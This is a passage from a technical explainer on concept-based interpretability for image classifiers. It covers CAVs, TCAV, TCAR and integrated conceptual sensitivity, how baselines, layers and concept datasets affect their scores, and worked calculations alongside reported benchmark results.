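A CAV can also encode where the concept appears. Nicolson and colleagues made separate CAVs from images with stripes on the left and images with stripes on the right, and applied both to a network that had learned the class "striped triangles on the left". The left-stripe CAV scored high, but the right-stripe CAV's score often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. An analyst whose examples all had stripes on the right could thus conclude that the network ignored stripes.

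This problem is fairly easy to spot in a convolutional network, whose activations form a grid of positions with many channels at each. The analyst arranges the CAV's entries in the same grid and calculates the length of the vector at each position. If the lengths are uneven, the CAV depends on position. When Nicolson and colleagues did this for "dark borders" in skin photographs, most of the length was at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example pictures made the CAV more accurate but barely evened out the lengths.

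A concept also does not have one direction that works for the whole network. Nicolson and colleagues compared a step along a CAV in one layer with a step along a CAV in a later layer. They proved that the two can have the same effect on every input only if the computation between the layers is linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly with each step along the first CAV. Real networks are very unlikely to have this form. In a ResNet-50, even the best match the researchers found in the later layer was not exact.

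To see how often this changes the verdict, they calculated a consistency score for each concept and class:

consistency = |2 × (share of layers scoring above the random CAVs) − 1|

The score for consistency between layers is 1 if the effect has the same direction in all layers and 0 if the layers are evenly split. The average was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs. In 23% of cases on Elements and 14% on the photographs, the score was 0.5 or lower, meaning the effect in at least a quarter of the layers had the opposite direction from the rest. For the class "solid red squares", crosses had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although the CAVs in every layer detected shapes with more than 93% accuracy. Testing several layers reveals such conflicts, but it doesn't show which layer is right.

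### Compared with what?

A CAV points from pictures without a concept toward pictures with it, so its direction depends on both sets. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with a network that detects melanoma in skin photographs, using CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. The CAVs were only 50 to 65% accurate when the comparison set was random skin photographs, but 60 to 75% accurate when it was photographs that experts had labelled as lacking the feature.

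Among the better CAVs, the one for regular vessels was most similar to the one for irregular vessels, with a cosine similarity of 0.11, even though the two concepts are opposites. Its similarity to every other concept was zero or negative. This didn't happen with the random comparison set. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared comparison set was responsible, and the arithmetic of averages supports this explanation. If the comparison set contains no visible vessels, "regular minus absent" and "irregular minus absent" both include the difference between having no vessels and having some. To isolate regularity, the analyst would have to compare regular vessels with irregular ones.

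Nicolson and colleagues decided that the TCAV scores for the medical features were not interpretable, even though the scores looked plausible. Many agreed across layers, and the irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. The scores also looked much the same with either comparison set.

### Concept pictures from another collection

Few training sets have concept labels, so analysts often take their concept pictures from a ready-made collection. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested whether the choice of collection matters. Using a single ResNet18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene, they trained CAVs for 32 concepts twice, once with pictures from ADE20k and once with pictures from Pascal.

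Both sets of CAVs detected their concepts well, with an average AUC (50% is chance, 100% is perfect) of 92% for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. Yet the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same concept was only about 0.08. Among the five pairs listed, the most similar, for "ceiling", reached 0.27, and the pair for "rock" was slightly negative. The layer has 512 activations, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.04, so the two CAVs for a concept were on average barely more alike than chance.

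Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets are the cause. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to be close views of a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show whole rooms. A "bed" direction learned from Pascal could easily also encode sleeping dogs.

Some of the difference may come from the classifiers rather than the contents of the pictures. The CAVs were classifier weights, which depend on both the concept and the unrelated variation that the classifier has to cancel. Two CAVs can therefore differ greatly even if the concept moves the activations in the same direction in both collections. Comparing CAVs from two halves of one collection would show how much of the disagreement comes from the classifiers.

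Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend concept pictures that resemble the network's training data. To check the resemblance, they retrained the network's last layer on each picture collection to imitate the network's original predictions. The retrained layer matched those predictions for 75.7% of pictures in ADE20k and 63.7% in Pascal. If a layer trained on those pictures can't reproduce the network's decisions even with the network's own features, explanations based on a few labelled concepts will miss at least as much.

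In the version published in 2023, Ramaswamy and colleagues also report that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. On a scale adjusted for how common each label is, median precision was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden and 37.5% for the scene classes. They argue that a network is unlikely to recognise a bathroom by first recognising a shower if showers are harder to learn than bathrooms.

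### Learned directions against reference directions

Later work confirms that concept directions can fail to transfer, and it had a reference to compare them with. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) studied networks converted into concept-based ones after training. The conversion keeps the original activations, uses vectors such as CAVs to reduce them to one number per concept, and trains a final classifier on those numbers alone. In principle, every prediction is then based on named concepts.

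Good predictions are weak evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest. When Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concept vectors with the same number of random ones, accuracy fell only slightly, because each random vector still carries some information about the activations. If the activations vary in only m dimensions, m random vectors are enough for the final classifier to reconstruct them and solve the task as the original network did.

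They therefore examined the directions themselves, using Elements. The task was to classify images of single objects, and they trained the concept vectors on four kinds of picture:

| Concept pictures | Cosine with reference direction | Concept accuracy on these pictures | Concept accuracy on the task's images | Task accuracy, trained final classifier | Task accuracy, fixed correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
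| Single objects, as in the task | 0.96 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.97 | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.57 | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 0.47 | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |

The fixed rule in the last column assigns each combination of concepts to its proper class, so it works only if each concept number measures the intended concept. With vectors trained on abstract patterns, the rule was right 21% of the time. The trained classifier's results did not reveal this problem, and neither did the vectors' 98% accuracy on the abstract patterns, which is the figure TCAV users normally check.

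The second row shows a milder failure. The direction carried over almost perfectly, and probably only the threshold for calling a concept present was wrong. TCAV discards the threshold, so this error wouldn't affect its results.

The reference directions are also filters, because Schmalwasser and colleagues obtained them by training classifiers on the task's images with the true concept labels. In the two-activation example, the learned and reference directions would both be (1, −1), giving a perfect similarity of 1 despite a false sensitivity of −1. The study measures the harm done by unsuitable pictures but does not address the difference between filters and patterns.

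Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained vectors with another method after randomly corrupting a quarter of the concept labels. The resulting vectors still detected the concepts in the task's images with 98% accuracy, but their average cosine similarity to the reference directions was 0.02. Two nearly perpendicular directions can thus both detect a concept almost perfectly, and a gradient can easily have a positive dot product with one and a negative dot product with the other.

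Random labelling errors tend to cancel out, so they shorten a difference-of-means vector without changing its direction. Systematic errors remain however many pictures are labelled. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of an automatic labeller that reports a boat whenever a picture contains water, so the "boat" direction also includes water.

They also propose a check that needs no concept labels for the task. The analyst trains a classifier to distinguish the activations of the concept images from those of the task images. The more easily it separates them, the less likely the concept vectors are to transfer. On Elements, the estimated difference between two kinds of image correlated above 0.9 with the change in concept accuracy between them.

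### Regions instead of directions

Some concepts may have no single direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, describe a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows. The four classes might occupy the corners of a square in the activations, with the striped animals at opposite corners. Straight lines can then separate the four classes, but no single straight line separates the striped animals from the unstriped ones.

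Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the linear classifier with one that can draw curved boundaries. It judges a picture by whether its activations lie closer to those of the concept examples or to those of the other examples. The part of the activation space that it assigns to the concept is the concept activation region, and the global score for a class is simple:

TCAR score = (number of class inputs inside the concept's region) / (number of class inputs)

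The curved boundaries detected concepts considerably better than linear ones, especially in late layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar then compared the scores with the share of each class that actually shows the concept, according to human labels:

| Data | Correlation of TCAR with occurrence | Correlation of TCAV with occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeat recordings | 0.99 | 0.74 |
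| Bird photographs | 0.86 | 0.52 |

They conclude that TCAR describes the association between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV. This is correct if "association" means which concepts occur in which classes. For instance, TCAV linked American crows with yellow wings, which crows don't have.

But a concept can occur often in a class without affecting the network's prediction. The TCAR formula contains neither the class output nor its gradient, so replacing everything after the chosen layer would leave every score unchanged. On the biased bars, where 90% of vertical bars are green, green would get a TCAR score of about 0.9 for the vertical class in any network whose activations reveal the colour, even if the network ignores colour when it classifies. Any score that correlates perfectly with occurrence will make this error whenever the network doesn't use a common concept. TCAV's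 low correlations with occurrence are therefore evidence neither for nor against it as a measure of importance.

The same confusion arises in a medical example. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network on records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it. Doctors grade such cancers from 1 to 5, using two numbers known as Gleason scores. The network received both scores as inputs, but not the grade. Classifiers could predict the grade from the network's activations with 90 to 100% accuracy, and higher grades had higher TCAR scores for death. Crabbé and van der Schaar take this as a sign that the network had rediscovered the grading system. But neither result shows that the network uses the grade, because activations that merely preserved the two Gleason scores would also reveal it, and men with higher grades did die more often.

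## Integrated conceptual sensitivity, step by step

A smoother count or a better CAV still leaves the conceptual sensitivity as the slope of the output at a single point. In 2021, Schrouff and colleagues replaced the slope itself. Their integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) is a local attribution that measures how much a concept contributed to one prediction, compared with a baseline. If a stands for the input's activations, a′ for the baseline's activations and v for the CAV, then

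ICS(a, a′) = [(a − a′) · v] × ∫₀¹ ∇p(a′ + α(a − a′)) · v dα

Here p is the predicted probability of the class, which Schrouff and colleagues use in place of the logit. The factor in square brackets is the displacement, which is how far the input lies from the baseline in the direction of the concept. The integral is the average conceptual sensitivity along the straight line from the baseline to the input. ICS is zero if the input and the baseline have the same amount of the concept, or if moving along v doesn't change the probability anywhere on the line.

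The global score is the plain average of ICS over n inputs:

Global ICS score = [ICS(a₁, a₁′) + … + ICS(aₙ, aₙ′)] / n

This score has the same units as the probability, and its neutral value is 0 instead of 0.5. Each input contributes in proportion to its ICS, so an input with an ICS of 0.4 adds forty times as much to the score as one with 0.01.

### The calculation

1. Train a CAV as in TCAV and rescale it to length one.
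2. Choose a baseline. If it is an image, run it through the network up to the chosen layer to get a′.
3. Compute the input's activations a and the displacement (a − a′) · v.
4. Divide the line from a′ to a into equal pieces. At the middle of each piece, compute the gradient of p with respect to the activations and take its dot product with v.
5. Average these sensitivities and multiply the result by the displacement. This gives the ICS of the input.
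6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the other inputs of the class and average the results.

The line runs between two activation vectors, so the points on it need not correspond to any picture. Schrouff and colleagues mention using 50 points for the integral in one place and 100 in another. The layer methods in Captum's *Layer Attribution* documentation also default to 50 points, spaced unevenly by the Gauss-Legendre rule to reduce the error. The gradients from step 4 also give the ordinary integrated gradients of all the activations, so the programmer can still use the completeness check. The computer can calculate the gradients in parallel, but if a layer has hundreds of thousands of activations, the points may not all fit in memory.

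Schrouff and colleagues also changed the significance test. They resample the examples 100 times, and each time they train one CAV with the true labels and ten with shuffled labels. They keep a concept only if fewer than 5% of the shuffled CAVs classify new examples as well as the true one. They can then compare the ICS from the true CAVs with the ICS from the shuffled ones, for a class or for a single image. Like the original test, this one can't detect an unrelated property that the concept pictures share.

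### A formula for the last layer

For a network with two classes, the last layer's activations determine the probability through a logit z = w · a + c and the sigmoid function σ, so p(a) = σ(z). Suppose the baseline is the nearest point to a where the network is undecided, with a probability of 0.5 and a logit of 0. The shortest way there is straight against w:

a′ = a − z w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The displacement along the CAV is therefore

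(a − a′) · v = z (w · v) / ‖w‖²

On the line from a′ to a, the logit rises evenly from 0 to z. The sensitivity at each point is the slope of the sigmoid times w · v. The average slope of the sigmoid between 0 and z is its total rise divided by z, or (p(a) − 0.5)/z, so the average sensitivity is

(w · v) × (p(a) − 0.5) / z

Multiplying the two factors cancels z:

ICS = (w · v / ‖w‖)² × (p(a) − 0.5)

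Since v has length one, the quantity in the first brackets is the cosine similarity between the CAV and the network's weights. Making the weights ten times longer would multiply the logit's sensitivity by ten, but it would affect ICS only through the probability, and ICS can never exceed 0.5.

The network with w = (4, 0) uses orientation and ignores colour. For an image with a logit of 4, the probability is 0.982, which is 0.482 above the baseline.

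| Concept | CAV | Cosine with w | Sensitivity of the logit | Counts as positive | ICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | (1, 0) | 1 | 4 | yes | 0.482 |
| Colour | (0.1, 0.995) | 0.1 | 0.4 | yes | 0.0048 |
| Colour | (−0.1, 0.995) | −0.1 | −0.4 | no | 0.0048 |
| Orientation, badly estimated | (0.3, 0.954) | 0.3 | 1.2 | yes | 0.043 |

The sign count gives colour either the same result as orientation or the opposite one. In both cases, ICS gives colour a hundredth of orientation's score, because squaring turns a cosine of 0.1 into 0.01. But squaring also removes 91% of the score of a concept that the network uses if its CAV has a cosine of only 0.3. An analyst who sees a score of 0.043 can't tell whether the concept is weak or the CAV is poor. Schrouff and colleagues warn that a poor estimate of the CAV could make the value "dramatically small".

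The problem gets worse in wide layers. Suppose the analyst subtracts the average activations of 50 random examples from those of 50 concept examples, each activation varies independently with a variance of 1, and the true difference is 1.4 in the direction of w. Sampling error then adds about 0.04 per activation to the squared length of the CAV, before rescaling. With two activations, the squared cosine is about 1.96/(1.96 + 0.08) = 0.96. With 2,048 activations, it is about 1.96/(1.96 + 82) = 0.023, and the ICS of a fully relevant concept falls to 0.011. An irrelevant concept with equally noisy examples would get about 0.0002, so the ranking would probably survive, but the size of the score would depend mostly on the width of the layer and the number of examples. The sign count would still detect the relevant concept here, since an error of 0.2 along w rarely reverses a difference of 1.4.

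For the same image, the numerical integral depends on where the points are placed. Five points in the middle of their pieces give an ICS of 0.482 for orientation, which is correct to three decimals. Five points at the ends of their pieces give 0.388, because they miss the steepest part of the sigmoid, right next to the baseline.

A horizontal bar with a logit of −4 has a probability of 0.018, so its ICS for orientation is −0.482. If the analyst averaged over equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars, their scores would cancel and orientation would seem irrelevant, so the analyst has to average within one class.

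### Subtracting the concept direction

The other closed form holds for any layer and any number of classes. It uses what Schrouff and colleagues call the concept-forgetting baseline, which takes a step of length λ away from the concept:

a′ = a − λv

The displacement is then exactly λ. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point on the line moves a distance λ in the direction of v, so the probability changes at the rate λ∇p · v. ICS adds up this rate over the whole line, which gives the total change:

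ICS = p(a) − p(a − λv)

The integral disappears, and the analyst needs only the network's output at two points. (Schrouff and colleagues allow v to have any length here, but their proof treats it as an axis of length one. For a vector of length L, their definition of ICS would give L² times this difference.)

The choice of λ matters a great deal. For the same image and network, the scores are:

| Concept | CAV | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
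|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | (1, 0) | 0.0086 | 0.482 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Colour | (0.1, 0.995) | 0.0007 | 0.0086 | 0.482 | 0.982 |
| Colour | (−0.1, 0.995) | −0.0007 | −0.0059 | −0.018 | −0.018 |

When λ is small, the sensitivity hardly changes along the path, so ICS is approximately λ times the original conceptual sensitivity, calculated for the probability. Unlike the sign count, the average still accounts for magnitude, but saturation is a problem again. Orientation alone determines the prediction, yet it scores 0.0086 because the sigmoid is nearly flat at a logit of 4.

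When λ is large, even a slightly tilted colour CAV moves the activations across the orientation boundary. At λ = 100, one colour CAV makes colour look as important as orientation, while another equally accurate one gives a score near zero. Schrouff and colleagues describe both extremes and leave the tuning of λ to future work. A sensible λ has to depend on the scale of the activations, which differs between layers.

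Their concept-occluding baseline avoids this choice by setting λ separately for each input:

a′ = a − (v · a + b)v

Here b is the offset of the classifier that produced the CAV, rescaled together with v. This step moves the activations to the classifier's boundary, where its output favors neither the presence nor the absence of the concept. ICS is again the difference between the two probabilities. If the image lacks the concept, v · a + b is negative, so "occluding" the concept moves the activations towards the concept.

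### Seven baselines

| Baseline | Activations a′ | Same for every input? | Uses the CAV? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Those of an image with every pixel at zero | yes | no |
| White image | Those of an image with every pixel at its maximum | yes | no |
| Average | Those of the pixel-by-pixel average image, or the average of the images' activations | yes | no |
| Noise | Those of an image with random pixel values | yes, for one draw | no |
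| Maximum entropy | The nearest ones at which all classes are equally likely | no | no |
| Concept-forgetting | a − λv | no | yes |
| Concept-occluding | a − (v · a + b)v | no | yes |

The baselines that don't use the CAV may not produce neutral predictions, although Schrouff and colleagues call them uninformative. Only the maximum-entropy baseline guarantees equal probabilities for all classes, which means 0.5 each for two classes or 0.1 each for ten. Outside the last layer, the analyst usually has to search for this baseline numerically. Because a network is not linear, the average image and the average activations can also give very different predictions. The orientation network gave a 66% probability of vertical for the average image, but only 1 to 6% for the average activations.

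A black image is a poor baseline for concepts such as darkness. A dark photograph lies close to it along the darkness direction, so the displacement is small and darkness gets a low score even if the network relies on it. With a white baseline, the same photograph would have a large displacement. Neither score is wrong as an attribution, but the first explains how the prediction differs from the one for a black image, and the second how it differs from the one for a white image.

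### A positive score need not mean a positive influence

If the baseline doesn't use the CAV, reversing v changes the sign of both the displacement and the average sensitivity, so ICS stays the same. In the example, the CAV for "horizontal" is (−1, 0), and it scores 0.482 for a vertical bar, the same as the CAV for "vertical". This makes sense as an attribution, because the bar not being horizontal did raise the probability of "vertical". But the score doesn't mean that being horizontal makes the network more likely to classify a bar as vertical. The sign-based TCAV score distinguishes the two concepts, with 1 for "vertical" and 0 for "horizontal".

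The concept-occluding baseline has the same property because v and b change sign together and the boundary does not move. With the concept-forgetting baseline and a fixed λ, reversing v moves the baseline to the other side of the input. For λ = 1, the score is 0.482 for "vertical" and −0.018 for "horizontal". With this baseline, the sign shows the direction of the influence, but the scores differ in size because the probability can fall much further than it can rise.

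### One part of a larger sum

By completeness, the integrated gradients of all the activations add up to p(a) − p(a′), and rotating the coordinate system doesn't change this sum. An analyst can take v as one axis, add further axes of length one that are perpendicular to v and to each other, and calculate an attribution for each axis. ICS is the attribution for v. The attributions for the other axes, which usually have no names, make up the rest of the sum.

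The rest can be negative, so ICS can be larger than the whole change in the probability. Suppose p = σ(4a₁ + 4a₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (2, −2). All along the line from the baseline to the input, the logit is 0 and the gradient of p is (1, 1), so p stays at 0.5. Yet a CAV of (1, 0) has an ICS of 2, and a CAV of (0, 1) has an ICS of −2. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that ICS is unbounded and not complete, although they rarely saw values above 1.

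Another problem is that ICS can count part of the same change twice when concepts overlap, because it scores each CAV separately. In the last-layer example, the probability rose by 0.482. A CAV of (1, 0) has a score of 0.482, and a second CAV of (0.8, 0.6) has a score of 0.64 × 0.482 = 0.308. The two scores add up to 0.790, which is more than the whole rise. Adding ICS scores or turning them into percentages therefore makes sense only if the CAVs are perpendicular.

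In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) measured how correlation between concepts affects other scores that treat concepts one at a time, using simulated images where they knew which concepts influenced a network's activations. When they raised the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a relevant one from 0 to 0.6, the irrelevant concept's importance, as measured by a linear classifier's accuracy, grew by a factor of 8 to 12. With their own method, which scores all the concepts jointly, it grew by a factor of at most 1.2. They didn't test ICS, and their ground truth was a share of the variance in the activations rather than an effect on the output. ICS has an advantage here because it also depends on the gradient, but correlated examples tilt its CAVs too.

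Earlier methods had made concept contributions additive. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) inserts a layer that rewrites the activations in terms of concepts, and attributes the prediction to all the concepts at once. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) gives each concept its own part of the activation space and reports how much of the prediction these parts account for.

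The later paper *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) sets out when such sums are exact. For methods that reconstruct the activations from the concepts, the sum of contributions can differ from the prediction because the reconstruction loses information, or because the contributions don't add up even to the reconstructed prediction. For the three simple attribution rules the paper studies, the second source of error disappears if the output is a weighted sum of the concepts plus a constant. Integrated gradients don't need that condition, because completeness also holds for nonlinear functions. But a few CAVs chosen by a user will rarely capture everything in the activations, so part of the prediction usually isn't attributed to any named concept.

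### Similar calculations that are not ICS

Schrouff and colleagues describe ICS as the projection of integrated gradients onto the CAV, as does *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024). Taken literally, this means computing the integrated gradients of the activations and taking their dot product with v, which gives a different result from ICS. In the last-layer example, the attributions of the two activations are (0.482, 0), and their dot product with the colour CAV (−0.1, 0.995) is −0.048. ICS is 0.0048, which has a tenth of the magnitude and the opposite sign, because ICS uses the CAV twice.

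Captum's *TCAV Image* tutorial comes close to ICS in another way. It combines TCAV with integrated gradients but doesn't multiply by the difference between input and baseline, so it computes the average sensitivity along the line and then counts the signs. For the two colour CAVs, the average sensitivities would be 0.048 and −0.048, so the scores would again be 1 and 0. Integrating along a path removes saturation, but counting signs can still give irrelevant concepts extreme scores.

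### Removing a direction or changing the picture

The concept-forgetting and concept-occluding formulas resemble causal effects in comparing a prediction with and without something, but they change the activations rather than the picture. In the earlier example, the layer's first activation is the concept plus the brightness, its second is the brightness alone, and the network uses only the second. The classifier's CAV is (0.71, −0.71). For a picture with the concept and zero brightness, the activations are (1, 0). Occluding the concept moves them to (0.75, 0.25), which changes the output because it raises the brightness. Editing the concept out of the picture would give (0, 0) and leave the output unchanged.

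Colour raises a further difficulty because a bar without green still needs some colour. The occluding baseline leads to a point on the classifier's boundary between red and green, which does not represent a red bar. Doubling the step gives the original point's mirror image on the red side. Schrouff and colleagues caution that there may be no picture that corresponds to that point, and that if there is one, it might not be a good stand-in for a real change of colour. They found that such a picture may look the same as the original.

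Recent work on removing concepts from activations draws the same distinction. *MUtE* (2026) treats erasing a concept and changing it as two separate operations, and notes that there is more than one way to erase a concept. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) contrasts methods that remove one direction for a whole dataset with its own method, which learns from the activations the same classifier produces for a matched image without the cue.

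A matched image could also serve as a baseline for ICS. If a′ comes from the same bar in the other colour, p(a) − p(a′) is the true effect of colour on that prediction. ICS is then the part of that effect along the colour CAV, and the rest comes from changes in the activations that the CAV doesn't capture.

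## When ICS is more faithful than the original score

Schrouff and colleagues (2021, revised 2022) compared ICS with the sign-based score on networks in which they knew which concepts mattered. ICS was clearly better in deep layers. In early layers, or with an unsuitable baseline, it was often close to zero even for concepts the network needed. The comparison changed two parts of the score at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from the path integral.

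### Bars of two colours

The orientation network had three fully connected layers and classified every test image correctly. It did not use colour, although colour could be read perfectly from each of its layers. This makes it a good test of whether a score can distinguish a concept the network uses from one it only encodes.

The raw conceptual sensitivities were smaller for colour than for orientation. But within a layer they mostly had the same sign, and the original score counts only signs, not sizes. When Schrouff and colleagues resampled the example images, the score for colour flipped between 0 and 1. This may explain why Goyal and colleagues reported a score of 0 for colour on balanced bars in 2019.

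For individual bars, ICS gave orientation a value of about 0.5 if the bar was vertical and about −0.5 if it was horizontal. It gave colour a value close to zero in both cases.

To compare the global scores, Schrouff and colleagues calculated the model contrast score (MCS) separately for each resampled CAV. The table gives the median and, in brackets, the range containing 95% of the contrasts. The ideal contrast is 0.5 for the sign-based score, while for ICS a larger positive contrast is better.

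| Concept | Layer | Sign-based score | ICS, black image | ICS, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 1 | 0.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) | 0.46 (0.43 to 0.47) |
| Orientation | 2 | 0.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.33 (0.27 to 0.39) | 0.47 (0.45 to 0.48) |
| Orientation | 3 | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.42 (0.37 to 0.48) | 0.35 (0.34 to 0.36) |
| Colour | 1 | 0.93 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.41 (0.33 to 0.47) | 0.47 (0.45 to 0.47) |
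| Colour | 2 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.45 (0.38 to 0.50) | 0.36 (0.33 to 0.37) |
| Colour | 3 | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.56 (0.46 to 0.64) | 0.34 (0.33 to 0.34) |

All twelve ICS intervals lie well above zero, while five of the six sign-based intervals cover the whole range from 0 to 1. In those five rows, averaging over many CAVs might bring the sign-based contrast closer to 0.5. Averaging wouldn't help for colour in the second layer, where the contrast was 0 in almost every resample. There, the sign-based score for colour was as high in the network that didn't use it as in the network that needed it.

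The colour rows are the harder test because the orientation network encodes colour without using it. The colour network barely encodes orientation, so its orientation CAV is close to a random direction. ICS passed both tests.

The size of these contrasts depends partly on the baseline. The orientation network gives a black image a 0.62 probability of being vertical, so the probability can rise by at most 0.38 from that baseline to a vertical bar. The orientation contrasts of 0.33 to 0.42 are therefore about as large as one could expect. The highest exceeds 0.38, which is possible because ICS isn't complete. With the maximum-entropy baseline, the probability can rise by 0.5, and most of the contrasts are larger.

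A white image would be a poor baseline because the network gives it a probability of "vertical" close to 100%. That probability can hardly rise for real vertical bars, so orientation should score close to zero for that class even though the network relies on nothing else. If the baseline were random noise, the scores would depend on which noise image the analyst sampled. The network gives noise images a 60% probability of "vertical" on average, but the probability for each image is either very high or very low.

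### The harder case of correlated colour

In these bars, colour was unrelated to orientation. Schrouff and colleagues didn't repeat the test on biased bars like those Goyal and colleagues used, where TCAV gave its highest scores to a colour the network didn't use.

A calculation suggests that ICS would do better there than the sign count but would not be neutral. Take the network from earlier with weights w = (4, 0), which uses only its orientation activation, and suppose that 90% of green bars are vertical and 90% of red bars are horizontal. If the analyst makes the colour CAV by subtracting the average activations of the red bars from those of the green bars, the difference is 1 in the colour activation and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the orientation activation. The cosine similarity between this CAV and the network's weights is then

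0.8 / √(0.8² + 1²) = 0.62

For an image with a logit of 4 and the maximum-entropy baseline, ICS gives colour a score of 0.62² × 0.482, or about 0.19, while orientation with an accurate CAV scores 0.482. The sign count would give colour a score of 1, as in the 90/10 experiment. Colour's ICS is much lower, but an analyst who saw it would still conclude that the network relies on colour to some extent. Balancing colour and orientation in the examples would remove this error for either score.

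### Objects and scenes, layer by layer

On BAM, the photographs of scenes with pasted objects, Schrouff and colleagues fine-tuned networks of two architectures, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B3. The scene classifiers reached about 91% accuracy and the object classifiers about 80%. The published contrasts for ResNet50 cover three objects and three scenes in four layers. Three of these layers, called conv3, conv4 and conv5, are the outputs of successive stacks of convolutions, and the fourth is the last layer before the softmax, the step that turns logits into probabilities. ICS used the concept-forgetting baseline, which moves the activations a distance λ away from the concept, with λ = 100. These are the results for one object and one scene:

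| Concept | Layer | Sign-based score | ICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | conv3 | 0.04 (−0.36 to 0.51) | 0.00 (−0.19 to 0.23) |
| Dog | conv4 | 0.37 (−0.02 to 0.91) | 0.07 (−0.07 to 0.21) |
| Dog | conv5 | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.65) |
| Dog | last | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.75 (0.70 to 0.79) |
| Bedroom | conv3 | 0.55 (0.32 to 0.69) | 0.10 (−0.08 to 0.29) |
| Bedroom | conv4 | 0.42 (0.17 to 0.75) | 0.44 (0.17 to 0.68) |
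| Bedroom | conv5 | 0.85 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.72 (0.57 to 0.84) |
| Bedroom | last | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.90 (0.87 to 0.92) |

In the last layer, the ICS contrasts for all six concepts were between 0.73 and 0.92, and no interval was wider than 0.11. In conv3, five of the six intervals included zero.

Because the two scores have different ideals, a fairer comparison is to count the concepts whose whole interval lies above zero, meaning that the score was reliably higher in the network that needed the concept:

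| Layer | Sign-based score | ICS |
|---|---|---|
| conv3 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| conv4 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| conv5 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| last | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

By this count, ICS is far better in the two deepest layers and no better in the two earlier ones. In conv4, the sign-based score's six median contrasts even have a mean of 0.50, the ideal value. But the individual intervals there are wide, so a user with a single CAV could not rely on the score.

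With the concept-forgetting baseline, ICS can't exceed 1, so a high contrast also limits the score of the irrelevant concept. The contrast of 0.90 for bedrooms means that "bedroom" never scored above 0.10 in the object classifier. For birds, the contrast was 0.73, which gives a weaker limit of 0.27.

The early layers failed for different reasons. Classifiers could not identify objects from the early activations of either network, so conv3 had no usable CAV for "dog", and a score near zero is reasonable. The CAV significance test that Schrouff and colleagues propose should exclude such cases. But classifiers could identify scenes well from early layers, and the ICS intervals for all three scenes in conv3 still included zero. An accurate classifier is therefore not enough to make ICS informative.

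Deeper layers are not always better, either. On the bars with the maximum-entropy baseline, the contrast for orientation fell from 0.47 in the second layer to 0.35 in the third.

### How the baseline changes the result

The high contrasts in BAM's last layer depend heavily on the baseline. These are the median ICS contrasts for the same networks and the same layer with three baselines:

| Concept | Concept-forgetting, λ = 100 | Black image | Maximum entropy |
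|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboo forest | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Bedroom | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Bowling alley | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Backpack | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Dog | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Bird | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

All the intervals lie above zero, so each baseline separates the two networks. But the contrast for a bamboo forest is about thirty times larger with the concept-forgetting baseline than with maximum entropy. So no fixed threshold, such as 0.1, could mark a concept as important.

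The ranking of the concepts also depends on the baseline. Bamboo forest has the highest contrast with the first two baselines and the lowest with maximum entropy, while bird moves from last place to first. A user ranking concepts should therefore check whether the ranking changes with the baseline.

One layer earlier, in conv5, the black-image baseline gave contrasts of only 0.04 to 0.08, and the maximum-entropy baseline gave 0.00. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that this is due to the larger number of activations and a poorer match between the CAV and the integrated gradients. The poorer match matters more for baselines that don't use the CAV. The line from a black image to a photograph runs mostly in directions unrelated to the concept, so the displacement along the CAV is small. With the concept-forgetting baseline, the analyst sets this displacement directly.

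The high contrasts in the first column are thus partly due to choosing λ = 100. The last-layer contrasts show that this step was small enough on BAM to keep irrelevant directions from changing the predictions, but it could be too large in a network with smaller activations. Computing contrasts for several values of λ would have shown how wide the useful range is.

Contrasts for random directions would also have helped. In their 2019 benchmark, Yang and Kim compared the two networks' scores for random CAVs as well as for the dog CAV.

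### Examples per activation

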